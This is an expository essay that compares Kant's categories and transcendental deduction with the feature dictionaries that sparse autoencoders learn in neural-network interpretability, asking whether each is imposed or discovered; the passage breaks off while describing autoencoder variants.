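# Kant's categories and the feature bases used to interpret neural networks: imposed or discovered?

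## What are Kant's categories, and what is a feature basis?

Kant's categories are twelve very general concepts, including cause and substance, that the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) believed were necessary for experiencing any object. A feature basis is a set of directions researchers use to describe the internal states of an artificial neural network, ideally with each direction standing for one understandable property of the input. In both cases, one can ask whether the concepts or directions are discovered in what they describe or imposed by whoever describes it.

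To start with Kant, suppose the sun shines on a stone and the stone grows warm. Someone who judges that the sun warms the stone does more than report two perceptions, because they add the claim that the sunshine caused the warmth and would do so again in the same circumstances. Nunez starts from this case in *No Inference Necessary* and notes that, according to common sense, we know such things all the time. But nobody sees the causing as a third item next to the light and the warmth, so we can ask where the idea of causation came from.

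In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic drew up dictionaries of directions for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The largest has about 34 million entries, and entry 31,164,353 responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations occur on references to the bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge and to the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. When the researchers held the entry at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to write as though it were the bridge. The method learned this direction from data, without the researchers specifying the bridge in advance. They had, however, chosen the form of the description: a weighted sum of directions, only a few of them active at once, from a list of a set length.

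### Kant's terms

In *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, second edition 1787), Kant called knowledge a priori when it is absolutely independent of all experience. A man who digs away the foundations of his house can know that it will fall before it does, but he does not know this a priori, because he first had to learn from experience that bodies are heavy. Kant accepted that all our knowledge begins with experience, but not that it all arises out of experience, since the mind might add something of its own once impressions set it to work. He used two marks to detect such additions, necessity and strict universality. Observation can show only that things are so and that no exception has been found yet. The judgement that every alteration must have a cause allows no exceptions, so Kant inferred that it could not come from observation.

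Kant uses "intuition" to mean what the senses give before anyone thinks it under a concept, such as this warmth, here, now, rather than a hunch. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* explains that an intuition relates to its object immediately and is singular, whereas a concept relates to it through a mark that many things can share. Kant thought knowledge needs both, and wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that "Thoughts without content are empty, intuitions without concepts are blind." He also used "experience" more narrowly than we do, to mean perceptions that fundamental concepts have connected so that they present objects with properties and causal relations. Kant scholars still disagree about how much a perceiver could take in without those concepts.

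For Kant, a category is a concept of an object in general, one that anything must fall under to count as an object of experience. Most concepts, such as "metal" or "bridge", are instead empirical, meaning that people acquire them from examples. Kant derived his list of categories from the basic forms of judgement. The form "if this, then that" yields cause and effect, and the form that ascribes a predicate to a subject yields substance and its properties. He thought this method improved on that of Aristotle, who by his account had picked up categories "as they came his way" and so could never show that the list was complete.

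| Group | Categories | What the group concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Unity; plurality; totality | Whether we think something as one, as many, or as many forming one whole |
| Quality | Reality; negation; limitation | What is present, what is absent, and what is present only within bounds |
| Relation | Substance and accident; cause and effect; community (reciprocal action) | What bears properties, what follows from what, and what interacts |
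| Modality | Possibility–impossibility; existence–non-existence; necessity–contingency | Whether something can be, is, or must be |

In each group, the third category combines the other two. Totality, for instance, is plurality considered as unity. Kant held that narrower a priori concepts such as force and action are derived from cause, but he claimed that there are exactly twelve basic ones.

According to the *Critique of Pure Reason*, we can think any object of experience only by means of the categories, a thesis Kant defended in the argument he called the transcendental deduction. It follows that we do not find the categories by inspecting experience and noting what recurs. To think of A as the cause of B is to think that B follows from A necessarily and under a rule without exceptions, but appearances give us only cases in which B usually follows. For substance, Kant offered a thought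 experiment. If you remove from your concept of an object every property that experience taught you, you still cannot remove the thought of it as a substance, or as belonging to one. He compared his proposal to that of Copernicus, who made progress by letting the spectator revolve instead of the stars. If objects conform to our concepts, we can understand how a priori knowledge of them is possible, but such knowledge reaches only things as they appear to us, not things as they are in themselves.

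The Scottish philosopher David Hume had given the rival answer. His rule, restated in *Of the Idea of Necessary Connection*, a section of his *Treatise* (1739), was that every idea derives from an impression, so anyone who claims an idea of necessity must produce the impression behind it. Hume could not find that impression in objects. He observed that heat constantly attends flame, but that we cannot even conjecture what connects them. In a passage that Miren Boehm singles out as a summary of his findings, he located a change in the observer instead. After enough repetitions, custom carries the mind from one object to its usual attendant, and we mistake the feeling of this transition for a connection between the objects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* (2009) points out that this theory is economical because association needs nothing beyond the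 perceptions themselves.

Kant agreed with Hume that no search through experience could justify the concept of cause. Hume concluded that the concept does not legitimately apply to objects, but Kant concluded that its justification must lie elsewhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality*, Kant thought Hume had come closer to the problem than any other philosopher, but had considered only cause and effect and missed the problem's full generality.

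### Activations, directions and bases

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, or vector, called its activation. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model whose main layer has 512 neurons, so the layer's activation for each fragment of text is a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons (this one up a little, that one down a lot), and one can measure how far any activation extends along it. Some directions have an obvious meaning. In systems that represent words as vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests a direction for gender.

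A basis, in the strict sense, is a set of directions such that every vector in the space is a weighted sum of them in exactly one way. A space of *n* dimensions needs *n* of them. The neurons form one basis, but there are infinitely many others. In the plane, the point (3, 1) is three steps along the first axis and one along the second. It is also two steps of (1, 1) plus one step of (1, −1), and nothing about the point makes either description better.

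Sometimes a layer of a neural network has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing about the network singles out one set of coordinates for the layer's activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why. If we apply an invertible linear map *M* to a layer's activation *h* and change the weights *W* that multiply it to *WM*⁻¹, the coordinates change but the network behaves exactly as before, because *WM*⁻¹*Mh* = *Wh*. Many layers contain a step that breaks this symmetry, such as replacing each negative coordinate with zero. The neurons' own directions are then special, and it is at least sensible to ask what a single neuron means.

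### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues examined responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two neurons from an image classifier, one for lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B whose triggers fall into several well-separated clusters. Some neurons in image models respond cleanly to curves, but Elhage and colleagues judged clean neurons rare in large language models. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in their review of the field, *Open Problems in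 Mechanistic Interpretability*, that biological neurons show the same mixing.

One possible reason is that the neurons are a poor choice of axes. The network may represent each property along its own direction, but with those directions at an angle to the neurons, so each neuron responds to several properties. If this were the only reason, a suitable change of basis would separate the properties.

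The more radical superposition hypothesis holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions, as overlapping directions. For example, a network can store two features, of strengths *x*₁ and *x*₂, in one dimension by pointing them in opposite directions, which gives the single number *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. It then reads the first feature as *h* when *h* is positive and the second as −*h* when *h* is negative, and reads each as zero otherwise. It recovers both exactly when *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0, but loses both when each is 0.8, because they cancel. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, both occur together on one input in 400. A space of many dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, so a feature stored along one direction has only a small component along the others.

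Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it in. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. As the features grew rarer, the networks stored more of them, at first in opposed pairs like the one above and then in more elaborate shapes. This establishes that superposition occurs, but the researchers could check the result against a list of features they had written themselves. No such list exists for a real language model, and they write that it is very unclear how far the findings carry over.

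Polysemantic neurons don't prove the superposition hypothesis either, though papers still routinely present superposition as their cause, as *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) does. Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but so can feature axes that are tilted relative to the neurons, as the forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* notes, drawing on a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda. Bricken and colleagues trained networks so sparse that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with the example of a single on–off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3,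 about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that fires for two.

### Dictionaries and latents

If neurons are the wrong units and there may be more features than dimensions, the natural move is to look for a longer list of directions. Such a list is a dictionary. It describes an activation **x** as

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₖ**d**ₖ

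where **b** is a constant offset, the **d**'s are the directions, and the *f*'s state how active each one is, with nearly all of them zero on any given input. The usual tool for finding it is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active directions. For the layer with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. On Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word), and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals.

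People call these dictionaries "overcomplete bases", or simply bases. Strictly, they are not bases, because a set with more directions than dimensions can describe the same point in more than one way. For example, if we add the diagonal (1, 1) to the two axes of the plane, the point (2, 2) is two steps along each axis, two steps along the diagonal, or one step along all three. Sparsity, the preference for few active directions, selects the description that uses only the diagonal. A true basis doesn't need this preference because it gives each point only one description.

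The literature also tends to use "feature" for two different things. A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, with its direction. A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents internally. Templeton and colleagues call their latents features, but their best-known example shows that the two do not match by definition. At weaker activations, the Golden Gate Bridge latent also responds to similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time this latent is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge, so a name taken from the strongest examples gives false security. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the model may use weak activation to register low confidence, or may group related ideas, or that the autoencoder may have separated the features badly, in which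 case the imprecision comes from the method.

Researchers have found it hard to define a feature independently of the method used to find it. Elhage and colleagues tried three working definitions and leaned towards one that says a feature is roughly whatever would have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network, though nobody has such a network. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They didn't choose between the two, but they took the recurrence of similar latents across models as a sign that features have some existence beyond any single model.

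One way around the difficulty is to propose human concepts first and then look for parts of the network that correspond to them, which Sharkey and colleagues contrast with searching for whatever units the network has. This raises two questions about a feature basis. The first is whether someone can impose it by fixing the list in advance and requiring the network's states to fit, as Kant held that every object of experience must fit his twelve categories. The second is whether anyone can validate it by showing that its directions are the network's own, rather than assuming a linear and sparse form and finding that the activations roughly fit.

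## How did Kant argue that every object of experience falls under the categories?

Kant argued in two stages. In the metaphysical deduction he tried to show that the categories come from the understanding, his name for our ability to think and judge. In the transcendental deduction he tried to show that concepts with this origin still apply to whatever the senses present. In *Kant's Metaphysical and Transcendental Deductions of the Categories*, Hoeppner splits the second task in two, because a concept can be empty in two ways. It may fail to be about anything, or it may be about something that doesn't exist or isn't as the concept represents it. Kant therefore had to show that the categories are about objects of experience and that those objects are as the categories represent them.

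### From forms of judgement to categories

Kant started from the fact that we use concepts to make judgements. In "Every body is divisible", the concept "divisible" is general, so it doesn't pick out any object by itself. According to Hoeppner, such a judgement needs four things to be true or false of something: a predicate ("divisible"), a subject that narrows down what the predicate applies to ("body"), a combination of the two ("is"), and some actual or possible sensory encounter with bodies. Without that encounter, each concept would only lead to another concept. On his reading, these four requirements correspond in order to the four headings under which Kant classified judgements.

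| Heading | Forms of judgement |
|---|---|
| Quantity | All S are P; some S are P; this S is P |
| Quality | S is P; S is not P; S is non-P |
| Relation | S is P; if S is P, then T is Q; either S is P or S is Q |
| Modality | Possibly S is P; S is actually P; necessarily S is P |

Kant then claimed that the operation that unites concepts in a judgement also unites what the senses give us into the perception of an object. A category is a form of judgement used in this second way. The *Critique of Pure Reason* gives substance as an example. Logically, either concept in "All bodies are divisible" could be the subject, since we could also say that something divisible is a body. Once we think of the body as a substance, it must be the subject and divisibility its property. In the same way, the "if–then" form of judgement becomes the category of cause, and the "either–or" form becomes the category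 of community.

Many readers find the general idea plausible but don't accept Kant's list of categories. Basmaci (2024), in *Circumventing the Metaphysical Deduction*, complains that Kant hardly tried to show that his forms of judgement are necessary or complete, and repeats a common charge that he took them from the logic textbooks of his time. A follower of Hume could then ask whether these forms are more than the habits of eighteenth-century European philosophers. Some of the matches between forms of judgement and categories also look forced. Read side by side, Kant's two tables pair "all S are P" with unity and "this S is P" with totality, which seems the wrong way round. It is also hard to see how a choice between alternatives becomes the thought of two things interacting. Kant conceded that we can't explain why we have just these twelve categories, any more than we can explain why we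 perceive things in space and time.

Basmaci proposes to derive the categories from what a single self-consciousness needs to hold space and time together, rather than from the table of judgements. He calls them "intellectual solutions to spatiotemporal puzzles". This would give us a reason for having these categories rather than others, but it would also narrow their scope. Kant held that the categories extend to any being that receives its material through senses, even senses unlike ours, whereas Basmaci ties them to space and time.

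It is debatable how much a weak list of categories damages the rest of Kant's argument. Hoeppner thinks the transcendental deduction can't reach its conclusions without the metaphysical deduction. But much of the transcendental deduction concerns whether experience needs any a priori concepts at all, and one can assess that part without accepting that there are exactly twelve categories.

### A question of entitlement

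Kant borrowed the word "deduction" from lawyers, who distinguished questions of fact from questions of right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a *Deduktion* in the law of the Holy Roman Empire was an argument that justified a claim to property by its history. Someone can live in a house for years without owning it, and people can likewise use a concept for years without being entitled to it. Kant's examples of such concepts were fortune and fate. John Locke had described how sense impressions first prompt us to use our concepts. Kant thought this account useful, but it only explained how we came to possess the concepts. Experience can justify an empirical concept but, as Hume had seen, it can't justify the concept of cause.

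Kant thought that nothing can appear to us outside space and time, because these are the forms in which we perceive anything at all. But he had not yet shown that appearances must also fit the categories. They might be so confused that nothing ever followed anything else by a rule, and then the concept of cause would be empty. He thought a representation and its object could agree in two ways. The object can make the representation possible, as when we learn a concept from examples, or the representation can make the object possible, in the sense that it sets conditions that anything must meet before we can know it as an object. A transcendental deduction has to show that the categories relate to objects in the second way.

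### From self-consciousness to objects

Kant rewrote the deduction for the second edition, published in 1787. The new version's main premise is that "it must be possible for the 'I think' to accompany all my representations." By representations, Kant means mental states that present something, such as perceptions and thoughts. He calls the awareness of them as one's own apperception. The premise requires only that each of us be able to claim our representations as ours, not that we always be thinking about ourselves.

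But how do I know that the person who heard the first note of a tune is the person who now hears the last? Hume and Kant agreed that I don't find a self when I look inward, only particular perceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Kant's way out in eight steps, which come down to these:

1. I am conscious of myself as the same subject of different mental states.
2. I am not directly conscious of this subject.
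3. So I must be conscious of its identity indirectly, through some unity among the states themselves.
4. Association, the process by which Hume thought perceptions become linked, cannot account for that unity.
5. The only remaining explanation is synthesis by a priori concepts.

Synthesis is the act of putting different representations together and grasping them as one. Jonathan Bennett, in an explanatory note in his translation of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, gives the example of someone who sees something white and square, feels that it is hard, notices a certain smell, and unites all this in the thought of a peppermint. The senses supply the whiteness and the smell, but Kant held that they can never supply the combination. In support of the fourth step, he objected that the consciousness accompanying each perception is "in itself dispersed". A Humean could add a second perception that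 registers the first, but this would only be one more separate item, and no item in the series is conscious of the series as belonging to one subject.

Kant also argued from the way we represent objects. Someone who says "When I carry a body, I feel weight" reports only what goes together in their own experience, while someone who says "The body is heavy" claims that the weight belongs to the body, whatever state the speaker is in. In the *Prolegomena* (1783), Kant drew the same distinction between saying that a stone grows warm when the sun shines on it and saying that the sun warms the stone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Kant and Hume, only the second claim, that the sun causes the heat, has to hold at all times and for everyone.

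Kant thought association couldn't justify the stronger claim because it depends on each person's history. One person connects a word with one thing, and someone else connects it with another. We therefore need a way of ordering perceptions that doesn't vary from person to person, and he identified it with judgement. Because he took the categories to be the forms of judgement applied to what we sense, he concluded that anything we can perceive as an object must fall under them. Paul Guyer, a Kant scholar, objects that the weak step is the link between the categories and the forms of judgement, and that Kant never made it plausible that they are simply the same forms in another use.

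Kant called all this only the beginning of a deduction. He still had to show that the categories apply to everything we sense, and his argument started from how we represent space and time. We perceive things in space and time, but we also represent space and time themselves as single wholes with parts, and he argued that this unity, too, depends on synthesis. To perceive a house, I have to put its parts together in one space, which involves the category of quantity. To perceive water freezing, I have to place the liquid and solid states in one time, which involves the category of cause. If everything we sense is in space or time, and we can't represent space and time as unified without the categories, then everything we sense falls under the categories.

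### The house and the ship

Kant's example of freezing water takes up only a few lines. He defended the category of cause at greater length in a later chapter, the Second Analogy, where he argued that all alterations conform to a law of cause and effect.

Suppose you walk around a house and see the front, then a side, then the back. Later you watch a ship drift downstream and see it first higher up the river, then lower down. Your perceptions come one after another in both cases, yet you take the parts of the house to exist at the same time and the positions of the ship to follow one another. You can't learn this difference from the sequence of your perceptions alone, because both cases have one. You also can't compare the events with time itself, because nobody perceives time, and nothing visible in an event shows when it happened.

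Kant answered that you could have viewed the house in a different order, starting from the back, but not the ship's journey. If A is the earlier perception of the ship and B the later one, then, in the translation that Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reproduces, "the perception B can only follow A in apprehension", where apprehension means taking something in. To treat this order as the ship's, and not just as the order in which you happened to look, you have to think of it as necessary. According to the *Critique of Pure Reason*, you do this with the concept of cause and effect. On this view, something must determine the ship's later position by a rule, but it can be the current rather than the ship's earlier position. If Kant was right, we can't first observe events and then get the idea of cause from their regularity, as Hume supposed, because we already need that idea to recognise an event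 as an event.

The argument seems to have a gap. If the ship moved from A to B in plain view, I had to see it at A first, but it doesn't follow that the ship had to move from A to B. A defender can reply that Kant was asking what could entitle me to think the ship really was at A first, given that I can't perceive time, and not inferring that the ship's movement was necessary from the necessary order of my perceptions. The only candidate he found was a rule that fixes the order, so this version of the argument depends on how well he rules out other candidates.

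Scholars also disagree about how much Kant was trying to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality* describes Lewis White Beck's distinction between "every event has some cause" and "the same cause always has the same effect". Beck argued that Hume doubted both principles, and that Kant meant to defend only the first in the Second Analogy. *Kant, Causation and Laws of Nature* (Hutton, 2021) describes a similar dispute over whether Kant argued only that every event has some cause, or that a universal causal law governs every event. This matters because if every event had a cause but like causes didn't have like effects, we would have no grounds for expecting the next flame to be hot.

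### How a pure concept gets a rule for use

The logical relation "if–then" doesn't involve time. If a number is divisible by four, then it is even, but its being divisible by four doesn't happen first. In the ship example, however, cause concerns the order in which things happen. Kant dealt with this difference in a short chapter on what he called schematism.

An ordinary concept shares something with the things it applies to. The concept of a circle, for example, includes roundness, which we can also see in a plate. But nobody sees causality this way, so Kant looked for a "third thing" that resembles both the category and what we sense. He chose time because everything we sense is in time and, in his view, we know its general structure a priori. He called the resulting rule a schema and distinguished it from a mental picture, since no picture of a triangle could represent both right-angled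 and obtuse-angled triangles. Similarly, the concept "dog" supplies a rule for sketching a four-footed animal in general, without specifying a particular shape.

The schema of a category is a rule about time. For substance, the rule is to look for what lasts while everything else changes. For cause, it is to look for something that is always followed by something else according to a rule. Without its schema, substance would mean only something we can think of as a subject and never as a predicate. Kant thought we could do nothing with such an idea, since it doesn't show which things are substances. The schemata make the categories usable, but they also confine them to things in time. In the *Critique*, Kant admitted that he couldn't explain how we apply concepts in this way, and called it "an art concealed in the depths of the human soul".

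### Does the argument start from enough?

Robert Howell and James van Cleve doubt that the premise about self-consciousness can support the rest of Kant's argument. I can plausibly become conscious of each element of an experience as mine, perhaps one after another. But Howell argues that this wouldn't force me to unite them, and that Kant needs the stronger claim that I can be conscious of all of them together. He doesn't think Kant can establish this for every experience. Van Cleve thinks Kant needs an even stronger claim, that I actually am conscious of them together, because if I merely could be, it would only follow that the categories could apply.

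Derk Pereboom replies that the weaker premise is enough. He thinks Kant had to explain how I represent myself as the same subject of different experiences, which I do even for experiences I never have together, such as one from this morning and one from last year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, I may rely on the fact that one person's mental states are closely connected by inference and causation, in a way that two people's states are not. When these connections break down, as in multiple personality disorder, we tend to suppose there is more than one subject.

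This is a good answer to Howell, but it exposes Kant to a worse objection from Guyer. Kant hadn't ruled out that, if I recognise myself by the connections among my mental states, I may notice those connections by introspection and think about them with concepts I learned from experience. The argument from objects has a similar weakness, because a follower of Hume can say that the world is regular enough for everybody to form the same associations. Free association with words is a poor comparison for learning that fire is hot, because Hume thought repetition makes that expectation unavoidable. Kant made a strong case that experience of objects requires us to combine and order what we sense, but a weaker case that we couldn't have learned the concepts we use to do it.

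### Does it show only what we must believe?

In a 1968 article, "Transcendental Arguments", the philosopher Barry Stroud raised an objection that applies even if every step so far is correct. Suppose we couldn't have experience without believing that the world contains causes and lasting things. Holding that belief would meet the requirement even if the belief were false. To show that it is true, we could assume idealism, on which objects depend on how we experience them, or verificationism, on which a claim has meaning only if we could find out whether it is true. Both are controversial, and Stroud pointed out that anyone who accepted either could use it against the sceptic directly, without a transcendental argument.

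Stroud was mainly concerned with modern arguments that aim to prove the existence of a mind-independent world. Kant claimed knowledge only of appearances, which leaves a much smaller gap between how we must think of objects and how they are. But van Cleve argues that a gap remains, because Kant may have shown only that we always apply the categories, and we could always be applying them wrongly. Anil Gomes answers on Kant's behalf that the second half of the deduction addresses this by concluding that space and time themselves have the structure we represent them as having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses some doubt about this answer, suggesting that even on Kant's kind of idealism we might perceive space as flat when it is curved.

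Stroud later defended a more modest kind of transcendental argument, which shows that we can't give up certain beliefs and still think of a world independent of us. Mark Sacks objected that if we admit such a belief may be false, we will no longer feel justified in holding it. The modest version would be especially awkward for Kant, because he had set out to prove that we are entitled to the concept of cause, and Hume already accepted that we can't help using it.

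### Are the categories imposed?

People often summarise Kant as saying that the mind imposes the categories on experience. Conant, in *Why Kant Is Not a Kantian*, calls this the "impositionist" reading. On this reading, the senses supply material with its own character, and the understanding gives it a form from outside, much as a cutter shapes dough.

Much of what Kant wrote supports the view that the mind imposes the categories on experience. In the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he said that we ourselves put the order and regularity into appearances, and that we could never find it there if we hadn't. In the second, he said that the categories prescribe laws to nature. But he also said there that he could not ignore that the senses must provide material before the understanding combines it, and independently of the understanding.

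There is also a philosophical reason for the reading, which Conant finds in the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. Lewis accepted that we never have raw sensation first and concepts later, because experience always comes to us as a whole. But he insisted that the concept and what the senses give are independent and that "neither limits the other". He thought that if our concepts shaped everything we took in, our thinking would have nothing outside itself to be true to.

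Conant thinks this reading makes Kant defend the view he was attacking. He calls that view the layer-cake conception because it treats human perception as animal sensation with a layer of reasoning on top, and assumes that the lower layer would be the same without the upper one. According to Conant, Kant held that the ability to reason changes what sensing is for us. A human arm and an eagle's wing are both upper limbs, but adding an elbow to a wing would not make it an arm. Conant's main argument is that the impositionist concedes Hume's point. If the things we sense have nothing to do with cause and substance until we apply these concepts to them, then we are projecting the concepts, as Hume said.

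The second half of the deduction fits Conant's reading well. Kant argued there that the unity of space and time, which belongs to everything we sense, is the same unity that the categories prescribe, so we never perceive anything before the categories apply to it. Kant did worry in one passage that appearances might not fit the understanding at all, and an impositionist might cite it. Bennett notes that Kant was saying only that nothing he had said so far ruled this out, not that it could happen.

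Conant gives the better account of what Kant needed to prove. A form imposed from outside would explain why we see causes everywhere, but it wouldn't make us right to do so. But the remark about material that the senses provide independently of the understanding is harder to reconcile with Conant's reading. Lucy Allais takes a position between the two. She thinks that for Kant the senses acquaint us with objects, but a priori synthesis settles how to divide them up and classify them. Commentators still disagree about whether the unity of space depends on the categories.

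Even if the impositionists are right, the categories are imposed in an unusual sense. A researcher who insists on describing a network's states with a list of human concepts could have used a different list, and may find that this one fits badly. A Kantian perceiver can't switch to other categories or find that these fit badly, because without them there would be no objects of experience to compare them with. The categories also leave much to be learned from experience. Kant held that we can know a priori that the stone's growing warm has some cause, but not that the cause is the sun.

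## What does a sparse autoencoder fix in advance, and what does it learn?

Researchers can fix a feature basis in advance by listing concepts and looking for a direction that matches each one, but this leaves out any concept nobody thought of. With a sparse autoencoder, they fix only the form of the description and leave the directions to training. The resulting description leaves out whatever doesn't fit that form, including things people could easily have named.

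### Lists of concepts chosen by people

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors, which represent concepts from a list chosen in advance. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. She collects pictures of striped things (some of the sets in the paper had only 30 images) and random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of activations. The concept activation vector **v** is the direction at right angles to that boundary.

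To see whether the direction matters, the analyst asks whether the network's score for "zebra" would rise if she moved the activation of a zebra picture slightly along **v**. This sensitivity is

*S* = ∇*h*(**a**) · **v**

where **a** is the activation, *h* is the function that the rest of the network uses to turn **a** into a zebra score, and ∇*h* gives the rate at which the score changes with each coordinate. The final result is the fraction of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive.

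This procedure returns a direction for any set of pictures, even a random one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated it, typically 500 times, using different random pictures for comparison each time. They kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. The concept "striped" passed this test for images of zebras, and "red" passed it for images of fire engines.

Even when the analyst chooses the list of concepts, the data determine the direction for each one, and the test can show that a concept makes no difference to the network. But the analyst still decides which concepts to test. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes (classifiers that predict a labelled concept from activations) can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for. Their example is a small network that learned modular addition, the kind we use to add hours on a clock. It used a Fourier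 transform, which breaks a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect and would not have put it on a list of likely concepts.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It has an encoder, which measures how active each latent is, and a decoder, which uses those measurements to rebuild the activation. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used on Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes

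*f*ᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + *c*ᵢ)

for each latent *i*. Here **x** is the activation, after the researchers have multiplied all activations by one constant to give them a standard average size. The vector **w**ᵢ contains the latent's encoder weights, and the product **w**ᵢ · **x** is larger the further **x** extends along **w**ᵢ. The number *c*ᵢ shifts the point at which the latent switches on. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so *f*ᵢ, the latent's strength, is never negative.

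The decoder puts these strengths into the weighted sum given earlier to produce the reconstruction

**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₖ**d**ₖ

with one term for each of the *k* latents, plus the offset **b**. Training adjusts the **w**'s, *c*'s, **d**'s and **b** to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the activations:

Loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ (*f*₁‖**d**₁‖ + *f*₂‖**d**₂‖ + … + *f*ₖ‖**d**ₖ‖)

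The bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active latents and is weighted by λ, a number the researchers choose. The penalty includes the lengths ‖**d**ᵢ‖ because training could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by keeping every direction at length 1.

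This loss has no term for a bridge, a language or any other concept. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary has 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, and training determined all of the roughly 2.1 million numbers in the directions alone. The loss also doesn't depend on what the network goes on to do with the activation, so, as Bricken and colleagues note, the effects on the network's output can serve as a check. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text alone, yet the Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to photographs of the bridge. They could hardly have built in that response through their choice of loss.

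### When two descriptions fit equally well

Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional space contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, with no offset. It can rebuild the activation (0.6, 0.8) perfectly in two ways:

- 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), with a total strength of 1.4
- 1 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total strength of 1

The reconstruction error is zero whether the autoencoder uses the diagonal direction alone, the other two directions, or a mixture of all three, so minimising that error doesn't determine which it uses. If the diagonal has strength *t*, and the other two have strengths 0.6(1 − *t*) and 0.8(1 − *t*), the total is 1.4 − 0.4*t*. This total falls steadily as *t* rises from 0 to 1, so the penalty is lowest when the autoencoder uses only the diagonal.

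Whether that description is right depends on the network. Suppose (1, 0) stands for French and (0, 1) for legal text, and the network represents the two separately. If French legal text is common in the training data, a diagonal latent lowers the penalty whenever such text appears, so training favors creating one. Training favors the same latent, for the same reason, if the network has a dedicated feature for French legal text.

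Researchers have reasons to prefer sparse descriptions. Bricken and colleagues cite a long-standing hypothesis that many of the hidden factors behind natural data are sparse, and the few features they knew of in language models fitted it. They also needed an assumption like this, because one can't work out thousands of feature strengths from 512 numbers unless nearly all the strengths are zero. But sparsity is a poor guide when taken to extremes. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a large and sparse enough dictionary would have one latent for every data point, so it would reconstruct all the data without explaining any of it.

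The penalty also shrinks the strengths. If the dictionary uses only the diagonal, with strength *s*, the loss is (1 − *s*)² + λ*s*. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at *s* = 0.9, where it is 0.19, compared with 0.2 for a perfect reconstruction. Training therefore favors (0.54, 0.72) over the true activation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that this shrinkage occurs even when the right latents are active.

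### Other ways to keep latents inactive

Several later designs avoid the shrinkage. A gated autoencoder computes whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent a learned threshold, sets anything below it to zero, and leaves anything above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. In the example, the count is 1 for the single latent and 2 for the pair, while the summed strengths are 1 and 1.4.

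A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero, instead of using a penalty. If that number is one, only the diagonal can rebuild (0.6, 0.8) exactly. If it is two, the loss is the same for both descriptions. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each one to rebuild the activations.

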